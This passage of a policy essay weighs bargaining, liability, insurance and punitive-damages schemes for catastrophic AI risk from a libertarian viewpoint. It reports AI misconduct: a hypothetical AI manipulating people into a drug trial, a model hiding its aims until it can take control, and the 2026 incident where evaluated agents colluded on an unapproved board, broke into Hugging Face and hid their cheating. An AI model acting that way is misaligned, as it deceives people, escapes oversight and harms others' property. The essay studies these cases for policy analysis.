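Making the public pay to stop the run could be cheap, though it may sound outrageous. In the $20 billion example, it would cost $2.50 per person. Calabresi and Melamed thought courts would struggle to divide such a bill and political bodies were better placed to do it. An anarcho-capitalist would call the charge a tax, and a follower of Nozick could point out that Nozick thought a manufacturer's neighbours owed nothing for stopping a very risky process. The payment would also go only to the company, not to the patients who would have to wait longer for a cure.

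Calabresi and Melamed suggest deciding which side should have the right by putting the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. If that is uncertain, they would put it on whoever can most easily correct a mistake by making a deal. Both tests seem to favour the public over the developers. The developers control the models and know more about them, and a few companies could make offers to 8 billion people more easily than 8 billion people could organise an offer to them. But a patient waiting for a cure can still object that delay would also harm people besides the developers.

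It is less clear which kind of rule should protect the public's right, because with AI it is hard both to set a value in advance and to bargain. Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* explains that property rules suit cases where bargaining is easy but setting a value in advance is hard, and liability rules suit cases where setting a value is easier but bargaining is hard.

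Calabresi and Melamed think that if a polluter would harm so many people that he could never afford the official price, calculating it is wasteful, and forbidding the sale of land to him is more efficient. At a 0.1% risk of death to each person, the bill in the previous section came to $4.8 trillion for Americans alone. No AI company could pay that, so a ban would have much the same effect as a price, without the work of calculating one. At a risk of 1 in 80 million, the bill was $60 million, and it makes more sense to charge the company than to let one person's refusal stop it. So even someone who accepts this framework needs a rough idea of the probability before choosing between a ban and a price.

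A strict libertarian may refuse to consider any liability rule. *Rethinking Legal Rights*, a 1986 article in the Yale Law Journal, explains that such a rule lets a person compel a transfer and pay damages without negotiating first. To someone who believes in natural rights, this looks like legalised theft, even if the damages are fair.

Calabresi and Melamed have a partial answer. They argue that the law does more than charge a thief for what he took because he knew whose property he wanted and could have made an offer. A driver can't know whom he might hit, so he can't negotiate with his victims beforehand, and the law only makes him pay damages. The AI company is more like the driver, because it knows that it is endangering everybody but can't get everybody's agreement. A libertarian who lets people drive as long as they pay for accidents has therefore accepted one liability rule. She can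 still reply that she accepts it because each driver poses only a tiny risk, and that a company with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe should have to stop.

### The costs of correcting a failed bargain

Coase didn't think a failed bargain automatically justified regulation. He warned that regulators are fallible, face political pressure, have no competitors to keep them efficient, and will sometimes apply general rules to cases where they don't fit. He expected that doing nothing would often be the best policy, because regulation would cost more than the harm it prevented.

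This is a good reply to an advocate who moves straight from "they can't bargain" to "the state must act". But Coase also wrote that regulation could improve matters, particularly when many people are involved, as they usually are with smoke. He wanted economists to compare arrangements that could exist, instead of comparing an imperfect market with a perfect government or the other way round. The larger the expected loss from an AI catastrophe, the more wasteful a regulation could be and still be worth having.

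### Whether associations could bargain for everyone

Another reply is that people could let unions, churches, towns or consumer groups negotiate for them. If a million associations had 8,000 members each, an AI company would have to deal with a million negotiators instead of 8 billion. Coase similarly observed that a firm replaces many small bargains with managers' decisions, and that someone who owns a large area of land can weigh its different uses without bargaining.

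This makes negotiation easier but doesn't remove the need for consent. A voluntary association can negotiate only for people who have joined it, and anyone who wants to refuse can stay out or leave. If it could sell its members' safety over their objections, or bind people who had never joined, it would be acting much like a government. A libertarian might accept majority decisions in an association whose members had agreed to be bound by them, but not everyone on Earth will join one.

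A bargain among the developers themselves looks more promising, because there are only a few of them. Askell and colleagues think that many companies would like to develop AI more carefully but are afraid of falling behind, which is a problem they could solve by cooperating. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if they cooperate.
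- A company doesn't lose much if it is careful and the others aren't.
- A company doesn't gain much by breaking the agreement.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The last condition holds if the companies believe in the danger, since a catastrophe would kill their own staff and customers. The fourth is doubtful if the first company to build a very powerful model gains a lasting advantage. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but acknowledge that later entrants often do better.

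Even a successful agreement between the companies would leave out most of the people at risk. The companies would agree on a level of risk that suited them, and an executive may accept a 1% chance of death for a fortune that a farmer in Malawi will never share. A libertarian has good reason to welcome an agreement because it could still reduce the risk to everyone, but the farmer wouldn't have consented to the risk that remained.

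### Whether AI could make the bargain possible

The most original reply is that AI itself could do the bargaining. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, forecasts that AI agents will greatly reduce transaction costs in digital markets by searching, negotiating and making deals on people's behalf. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier (2025) goes much further and imagines that everyone will have a personal agent that knows their wishes and can negotiate with millions of other agents at once. Krier works on frontier AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

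For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma could charge diesel lorries for using their street. A delivery company's agent would then pay the fee or choose another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a price. Krier says the law must still determine who starts with the right, and he recognises that this choice affects who ends up richer and which deals people make.

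Krier suggests a bargaining club to deal with holdouts. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price she would accept for letting a developer build nearby, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that because everyone gets the same price, people gain nothing by exaggerating and may lose the deal.

This could discourage bluffing, but it can't satisfy people who honestly want much more than their neighbours. Suppose 99 homeowners would accept $1,000 each and one would accept only $1 million. If all of them must agree and each must be paid the same, the developer must pay $100 million. If the club can sell for less, the homeowner who wants $1 million no longer has a right to refuse. If the club included the whole world, some members wouldn't sell at any price.

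Krier suggests two more ways to discourage people from blocking a deal. Anyone who keeps naming very high prices might have to pay a regular fee, set as a percentage of the price, and any coalition that vetoed a project would have to compensate the people who lost by it. The second idea has some appeal for AI, because it would count the loss to patients waiting for a cure. But the fee would be grotesque if it were applied to people's lives, which Krier doesn't propose. With an annual fee of 1%, a woman who wouldn't accept a 1% chance of death for less than $10 million would have to pay $100,000 a year to keep her right to refuse, and few libertarians would agree to that.

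A person's agent could also have a conflict of interest, because the companies that make the most capable agents may be the same ones that want to buy people's consent. Krier expects competition to drive out agents that don't serve their users. This seems plausible for agents that book holidays or negotiate rent, where users can compare results and switch. But a user who sold her consent to a catastrophic risk for too little money might never find out.

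Krier doesn't claim that his system would handle catastrophes. He writes that a criminal who wants to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", and that the state must stop him. He also thinks no price can cover a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation, and that the state should prohibit actions that create such risks.

His first reason doesn't apply to an AI company, which has the lawyers and money to bargain. The second might, but his examples are man-made pandemics and nuclear weapons that anyone could build, not the training of a new model. He also opposes merging the AI companies into a government monopoly. A developer could therefore accept everything he says about catastrophes and still insist that its own training run is an ordinary commercial risk. To answer that, the advocate has to show that the run's chance of causing a catastrophe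 is high enough that no company could pay for the danger.

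## Testing whether insurance or damages could cover the loss

If bargaining fails, a free-market reader may ask why AI companies shouldn't pay for the harm they do, as drivers do. Under that rule, officials don't need to know how to build a safe model. The law professor Gabriel Weil says this is the rule's main advantage in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

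Suppose a bakery's van has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 million of damage. If the bakery has to pay for the damage, the risk costs it an average of $2,000 a year. A yearly brake inspection that halves the risk is therefore worth $1,000 to the bakery, so it will pay for one that costs less than that even if no regulation requires it.

Most bakeries don't have $1 million to pay in damages, so they buy insurance. An insurer can win customers by charging less to cover a van with good brakes, and it makes more money when the vans it covers have fewer accidents. For these reasons, LawAI, a legal research institute, describes insurers as private regulators. Its examples include the safety training and driver-monitoring devices that motor insurers use. Libertarians have little reason to object to rules that people accept by contract, and even Rothbard let victims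 sue. But insurance and lawsuits work only if someone can pay the damages and someone is alive to collect them.

### Shavell's judgment-proof firm

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court might order. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed how this affects safety in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). Suppose a company has assets worth *W*, and its work might cause a larger loss. Whatever the court awards, the company can't lose more than *W*. If it cares only about money, it will choose its precautions as if an accident would cause only *W* in damage.

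Let *L* be $1 trillion and *W* be $100 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point is worth

- 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion to society
- 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion to the firm

If the precaution costs $2 billion, the firm will do without it, even though it is worth five times that much to everyone together.

The mismatch can be worse for precautions that would make a disaster smaller. In the table, the chance of a disaster starts at 2%.

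| Precaution | Worth to society | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance from 2% to 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Cuts the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| Cuts the damage from $1 trillion to $50 billion | $19 billion | $1 billion |

The firm gains nothing financially by halving the damage to $500 billion, because that would still bankrupt it. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company in this position has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

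So far the firm has faced strict liability, which means it pays for any damage it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and Shavell showed that a judgment-proof firm may then behave better. Suppose a firm with $100 billion to lose could cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% by spending $1.5 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it only $1 billion on average, so it won't take it. But if a court would call the omission negligent, skipping the precaution costs the firm $2 billion on average, while a firm that takes it owes nothing even if disaster strikes, so the firm will spend the $1.5 billion.

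In a negligence case, the court has to know which precautions to expect, and Weil doubts that anyone does, because nobody has solved the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. He also points out that courts ask narrow questions in these cases. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether his trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, it would probably not ask whether a company should have trained its model at all.

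Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, close to the example's figure for *W*, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But when it sold shares to the public that November, the offer price valued the shares outstanding at about $1.1 trillion, all of which the shareholders could lose. A developer can fairly say that the owners of such a valuable company have almost the right incentive to prevent a $1 trillion disaster.

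The victims would still collect much less than $1 trillion, since the share price mostly reflects future profits that the disaster would wipe out. Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, so its suppliers would have claims too. The developer's argument also fails for larger disasters. Ball's cyberattack does $5 trillion of damage. If we value 100 million deaths at $2 million each, about a seventh of the official American figure, they come to $200 trillion, roughly 180 times Anthropic's value at the offer price.

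### When no court is left

A lawsuit needs a claimant, a court and a defendant with money, and human extinction would leave none of them. The threat of damages would therefore give even a rich developer no reason to guard against extinction. Weil adds that some disasters would leave many survivors but no working legal system, and the threat of damages would give developers no reason to prevent those either.

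Neither financial markets nor the developers' own fear of death supplies the missing incentive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore the possibility. A company could avoid the problem of collecting damages afterwards only by paying everyone exposed in advance, and no company could afford that at the higher estimates of the risk.

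### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance could fill the gap between *W* and *L*, as it does for the bakery, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy enough. If there is a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, full cover should cost at least $10 billion. Without insurance, the firm loses only $1 billion on average, so it would be paying $9 billion to protect other people. The law would probably have to make the firm buy the policy, and an insurer would have to be willing to sell it.

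Insurers like to cover many similar risks that are independent of each other. If an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of a fire that does $300,000 of damage in a given year, it can expect about 100 fires a year. A year with more than 130 fires will come less than once in 500 years, so the insurer can manage with annual premiums of $30 million and a modest reserve. If the houses stood so close together that either all of them burned or none did, the average loss would still be $30 million a year, but one year in a hundred the loss would be $3 billion, a hundred times that year's premiums.

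AI is more like the crowded town. Millions of customers may use the same model, so a flaw in it can hurt them all at once. The Casualty Actuarial Society has published a similar warning about cyberattacks, suggesting that actuaries reconsider how often they expect losses when many clients depend on one supplier, such as Amazon Web Services. Insurers could not pool the risk of an existential catastrophe, because one event would ruin both the insurer and every policyholder.

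An insurer also wants to know the most it could have to pay. It can write a limit into the policy, but that protects only the insurer. Weil told Filan that coverage tends to stop at around $10 billion, though he thinks the industry should test whether it could go higher. At $14.2 million per life, $10 billion would cover about 700 deaths, and any further deaths would be uninsured.

Lastly, the insurer has to estimate how likely the loss is. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* explains that economists use "risk" for dangers with known probabilities, whereas the threats from AI are new and there is little evidence about them. Insurers sometimes cover things with little history and charge more for the uncertainty, but here the uncertainty is enormous. If the probability of a $1 trillion loss is 1 in 100, the premium should be at least $10 billion, and if it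 is 1 in 1,000,000, $1 million is enough. Ed Pocock, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher, adds that Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of what it could do in a cyberattack, which kept it away from people whom insurers rely on to evaluate such models.

Optimists reply that cyber insurance once looked just as hopeless. Semafor recalls that insurers lost heavily on it in the 2010s because they had so little history to go on, then raised their prices, narrowed their cover and built better models. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article published by the OECD's AI observatory, adds that applicants for cyber cover must now answer long questionnaires about their safeguards, and pay less if the safeguards are good. It expects that AI insurance could develop similarly. This seems quite likely for everyday AI accidents. But cyber insurers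 learned by paying for one attack after another and staying in business, which they could not do with a catastrophe that ended the world.

### What insurers would cover in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had found only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself. The next month, TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025) reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI claims. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Berkley wanted to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could affect almost any modern business. AIG said it only wanted the option and had no plans to use it yet.

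In 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released a template that excludes a wide range of claims for damage caused by generative AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

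Some companies were selling new AI cover at the same time. The insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents, to start in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. It would pay for losses such as those from misdirected transactions and harmful outputs. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The same article quotes George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, as saying that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but no insurer seems to have offered cover on that scale so far.

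Gregory Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is mainly concerned that the shortage slows business. He proposes four government measures to build up a market in AI insurance, which he thinks would speed up adoption. The advocate worries instead that a developer that might do far more damage than it could ever pay for can go ahead uninsured, with most of the possible loss falling on other people. A hospital, by contrast, may well put off using AI until it can get insurance, because a lawsuit could cost it everything it owns.

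Anthropic, itself an AI developer, has raised doubts about whether insurance could cover the loss. It did so in its registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, because a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe the risks to investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that covering the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its further admission that it might not be able to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

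The filing supports premise 4 because it shows that a leading developer doesn't count on private insurance to pay for a catastrophe. An advocate shouldn't make too much of it, though, since companies list even remote risks in these documents so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. The filing also doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

### Making near misses expensive

If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts could charge more for the smaller accidents that come before it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in a 2023 blog post, "Foom Liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so fast that people lose control of it. Hanson would make developers strictly liable and calculate the damages, *D*, as

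*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed sum that makes even a harmless incident cost something, and *F* is a number greater than 1. *N* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that helped to cause the harm. The signs are that the AI improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deliberately deceived people, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property, and that its owner monitored it negligently.

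Suppose general-purpose agents hack into a company's database, hide what they have done and cause $10 million of damage. This case has four signs: agency, wide scope, deception and theft. If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3, the developer owes ($10 million + $1 million) × 3⁴, or $891 million.

The formula is easy to apply, and nobody has to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but this means it doesn't measure the risk. Many commercial products now show two of the signs, agency and wide scope, so an office assistant that deletes the wrong files could cost its maker nine times the damage or more. Legislators would also have to pick *M* and *F* with little evidence to guide them. With all eight signs and *F* at 3, the multiplier is 6,561, and a $100 million accident would produce a bill of more than $650 billion, which would again leave the firm judgment-proof.

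Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that the company can pay for but that could easily have been much worse. These damages would cover the uninsurable risk the company took. His example is an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a risky drug trial and manipulates people into joining, instead of reporting the difficulty to its supervisors. Some participants suffer terrible side effects and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a cleverer system might have hidden this until it could do something worse. Weil would set the punitive damages higher when a precaution against the smaller harm would have done more to reduce the larger risk.

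He gives Filan a numerical example. Suppose the company took a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of human extinction. On average, the first risk would cause 100 deaths and the second 8,000. At $14.2 million each, the 8,100 deaths come to about $115 billion, which the courts would spread over all the lawsuits they expected the system to cause. Nearly all of that amount depends on the chance of extinction. If the jury puts that chance at 1 in 100 million, the average falls to 180 deaths and the bill to about $2.6 billion.

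Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. He doesn't think juries have to get the figure right as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because a developer looking ahead will respond to the average award. This is true if the errors are random, but it is less reassuring if the experts are wrong in a direction nobody knows.

The plan also depends on near misses. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. He puts that loss at $10 billion, so the limit would be $10 trillion, which is enough to cover Ball's cyberattack. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion. Covering a catastrophe that did $200 trillion of harm would take 20,000 near misses. Weil accepts that if warnings are rare, his scheme won't do much about the most extreme risks, and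 that some form of approval before release may then be necessary. Misuse will probably produce plenty of warnings, since criminals try small frauds as well as large ones, but an AI system that waits to act until it can win might produce none.

Current American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed ordinary damages. A follower of Rothbard would reject the proposal anyway, since it makes a company pay for deaths that didn't happen. Nozick considered making people pay for risks that came to nothing, but he meant the money to go to everyone put at risk, and punitive damages usually go to whoever sued. A company might also hide a near miss or settle quietly with the victims if it could owe billions if the facts came out.

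### Sharing the loss among developers

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065, each American nuclear power site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator of a large reactor must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, no matter whose reactor failed. With about 95 reactors, this makes about $16 billion available in total. Operators are not liable beyond that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about any further losses.

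Victims can therefore expect to get much more than one operator's insurance would pay, and each operator has a financial reason to care whether the others are careful. But the $16 billion cap on liability gives operators no reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense if the purpose of liability is to compensate people, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. A libertarian should like the cap even less, because the state is protecting an industry from the claims of people the industry has injured.

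The scheme would also be hard to copy because there are only a few frontier developers. If six of them had to raise $1 trillion, each would owe about $167 billion, more than all the cash and short-term investments Anthropic had in September 2026.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Lawfare, September 2026) that frontier developers form a mutual insurer, an insurance company owned by its customers. Because members would share the cost of one another's accidents, the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. The three authors think ordinary lawsuits are too slow for this and usually end in a settlement that lawyers draft, without any expert inquiry into what went wrong. A mutual that investigated near misses could partly make up for that. Kvist co-founded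 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he would probably welcome a larger market for AI insurance, though he may also know more about it than most.

A mutual should appeal to libertarians more than the other repairs, because a private association can set its own rules without the state. An anarcho-capitalist could even treat it as a model. But companies would have to want to join. A judgment-proof firm gains little from insurance that mainly protects other people, so a voluntary mutual might attract only companies that were already careful, or offer too little cover to matter. If the law made everyone join, existing members could write standards that kept new competitors out. A mutual also can't pay out more than its members have. It could handle one member's $50 billion accident, but if the same attack hit several members, they would all need the money at once.

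### Pricing disasters that have not happened

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Daniel Carpenter (2026) would start by having the federal government require insurers to estimate the cost of the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks. Officials might describe an AI-driven attack on the power grid, for example, and ask every insurer what it would owe. This would cost little and restrict nobody, and people who argue about vague dangers would have to discuss a specific event.

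The exercise would help most with estimating the size of a loss and hardly at all with its probability, since an insurer can say what a described attack would cost without knowing how likely it is. Policy exclusions could also make the answers misleading. An insurer that has excluded generative AI from its policies may truthfully report that it would owe nothing, although the damage would be just as great. To be useful, the exercise would have to cover the whole loss, including the uninsured part. Even then, it wouldn't provide any money to pay the victims.

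Some people in the industry want the government to supply the money, according to the Hindustan Times article on insurance. A public guarantee would let insurers sell much larger policies. But unless developers paid the full price of the guarantee, taxpayers would be subsidising the risk, which is what Soares objected to in limited liability.

### Whether guarding against smaller disasters also prevents extinction

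These schemes could do some good in disasters that most people survive. A developer with $130 billion could pay for a $20 billion accident by itself, and a mutual might raise much of the money for a $200 billion one. After a $5 trillion cyberattack, the victims would recover a fraction of their losses, and the prospect of bankruptcy would have given the company some reason to be careful. Bloomberg Law's article discusses smaller harms, such as an agent making unauthorised payments or a robot injuring workers, and acknowledges that insurance may be largely irrelevant to harm on the scale of civilisation.

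A libertarian can still reasonably reply that liability for survivable disasters may also reduce the risk of extinction, because the same precautions often help against both. Suppose a company faces a 1% chance of a $50 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and a $100 million precaution would halve both. Halving the chance of the accident saves the company $250 million on average, so it will take the precaution. The chance of extinction then falls to 0.05%, even though no court could make anyone pay for extinction.

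Now suppose another $100 million precaution would halve only the chance of extinction, from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would save an average of 4 million lives but wouldn't reduce the damages the company could expect to pay, so a company that considered only liability wouldn't buy it.

How much a libertarian can expect from liability therefore depends on which precautions matter most. Better protection against model theft would help prevent small crimes as well as enormous ones, so ordinary damages give developers some reason to pay for it. But if a model would behave perfectly until it was strong enough to take control, there may never be a smaller accident that makes it worth paying for research into whether the model is hiding its aims.

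## Weighing the charge that the risk is speculative

Every test and price so far has started from some probability of catastrophe, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. A libertarian can accept all the reasoning that followed and still refuse to act on it, because she thinks the danger is speculative. That word can mean at least five things:

1. Nobody can describe a believable path from today's AI systems to a catastrophe.
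2. The probabilities that people quote are opinions, not measurements.
3. If a tiny chance of an enormous loss can justify restrictions, it can justify restricting anything.
4. The costs of restriction are certain, while the harm is conjecture.
5. If the danger were real, financial markets would show it.

People who call the risk speculative switch between different claims mid-argument, so it helps to ask a critic which one she means, because an answer to one may not answer the others.

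Only some of the critics are libertarians. Ball calls himself a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy" in Hyperdimensional. Broughel defends a "presumption of liberty" in *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute. In *The AI Future*, an article that Cato republished, Frazier (2026) wants rules that respect fundamental rights and distrusts predictions of both doom and utopia. The two writers in Breakthrough Journal have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe and don't present themselves as libertarians.

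### "No credible path leads to catastrophe"

Stories about AI catastrophes tend to have many steps. If five things must go wrong, and each has an even chance, the whole story has only about a 3% chance of coming true. In Bet On It's *AGI Doom AMA*, the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks any specific extreme outcome is unlikely, because most of the strange things people imagine never happen. He admits, though, that AI doom seems more likely to him than it did decades ago.

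Two writers in Breakthrough Journal want people to examine each step of these stories. Their example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads. But the study left open the possibility that AI might cause extinction by secretly producing enormous quantities of greenhouse gas. The writers wonder why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

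The advocate can reply that only one of the stories has to come true. If there were ten independent stories, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one coming true would be more than a quarter. But the stories probably aren't independent. Most of them need an AI system far more capable than today's, and none of those would come true if nobody built one.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI to help it make and release a deadly virus. One objection is that developers will train their models to refuse. Nielsen answers that some groups will want models without such limits, and that people can cheaply remove the limits from a downloadable model. Another objection is that nobody wants to end the world. Some members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, did want to. They attacked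 the public several times with chemical and biological weapons and, by Nielsen's count, killed dozens of people.

Nielsen thinks the best objection is that society will adapt, because the police, the intelligence services and the companies that make biological equipment will respond to small problems before they become large ones, with help from AI. He agrees that this has usually worked and expects it to keep working in the short term. But he worries that a sudden jump in what AI can do might leave institutions no time to respond.

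Nielsen doesn't offer the story as proof, and it assumes that superintelligence already exists. A critic who asked how present systems could lead to superintelligence can fairly say that he hasn't answered. Alexander tries to answer in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He argues that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, so at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments. Alexander may well be right about the trend, but we can't infer from it when a model will overtake people or whether people will lose control of it.

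A large cyberattack needs much less explaining. Ball says that some existing systems might already let criminals do devastating damage to hospitals, banks and power plants, and he expects biological weapons to become a real problem soon. Breakthrough Journal also argues that AI safety debates have paid too much attention to extinction and too little to plausible catastrophes. A nuclear war that AI helped to start could kill hundreds of millions of people, an outcome the journal calls unthinkable even if others survived. So the objection is weak against catastrophic misuse, where two of its best-known sources don't even raise it, but much stronger against extinction through loss of control.

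In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) complains instead that talk of apocalypse distracts people from what AI is doing now. He writes that the American military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. A libertarian should find that alarming, since a government did it. But his example is also evidence that people trust AI too much, which makes a larger accident more plausible.

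### What the break-ins of 2026 prove

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's computers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency.

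A libertarian who cares about property can judge these cases without a forecast, because the trespass was complete once the developer's software entered other people's computers without permission. No human criminal intervened between the developer and the victims, so the developer can't use Rothbard's rule that nobody is responsible for another person's crimes.

Breakthrough Journal gives a good reason to reject any claim by OpenAI that the agents acted on their own. According to its account, OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. They then received impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment, while OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. If the agents were tools doing what their training had taught them, whoever trained and ran them is responsible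 for the trespass. Similarly, English common law made owners pay for the damage their straying cattle did, even if they hadn't meant the cattle to stray.

The two writers add that they have seen no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models that companies have released with reasonable safeguards. They compare the incidents to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out where it fails. The comparison is fair about the cause, but a prototype that crashes on its own airfield harms only people who agreed to be there, whereas this incident harmed the property of someone who had not agreed to the risk.

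None of this proves that AI could cause extinction. The break-in killed nobody, people discovered it within days, and human hackers have used some of its methods for decades. An AI trying to take control would also need a way to survive once people started switching machines off.

The cases also justify less government force than an advocate may hope. A court could order OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face and to secure its own tests, but a trespass by one company doesn't show that a rival's training run is dangerous.

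### "The probabilities are only opinions"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate that of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for extinction by AI, because nothing like it has happened before and no theory predicts it. They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

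They object that a number looks as though somebody worked it out, though they have nothing against forecasting in general. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence, and they want people to do the same with claims about AI. Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?*, by a political scientist, likewise treats these percentages as measures of confidence. It also says that even minuscule odds would be worth discussing, because the consequences are so large.

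The most detailed recent survey is by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts in 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's anonymous answers and reasons and change their own. For each of 24 kinds of risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

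If companies and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave an average 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming practical and affordable safeguards, it fell to about 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, but remained at least 5% for all 24.

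These numbers are less frightening than they sound, because the study's definition of "catastrophe" includes anything that causes more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an equally serious loss of something like democracy or privacy. Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack would do fifty times the damage needed to meet the financial threshold. The list of risks also includes inequality and unemployment, which a follower of Mill should leave out. The percentages can't be added together either, since the risks overlap and one event might count under several of them.

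The choice of experts may also have raised the numbers. Of the 826 people the team invited by routes it could track, 163 completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Participants rated only risks in their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may be especially concerned about those risks. The team describes the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

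Other estimates come from different groups. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports figures from a project that uses AI systems as forecasters, and a much higher one from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives figures from nine expert forecasters and from a tournament of superforecasters. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

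| Who made the estimate | What would happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
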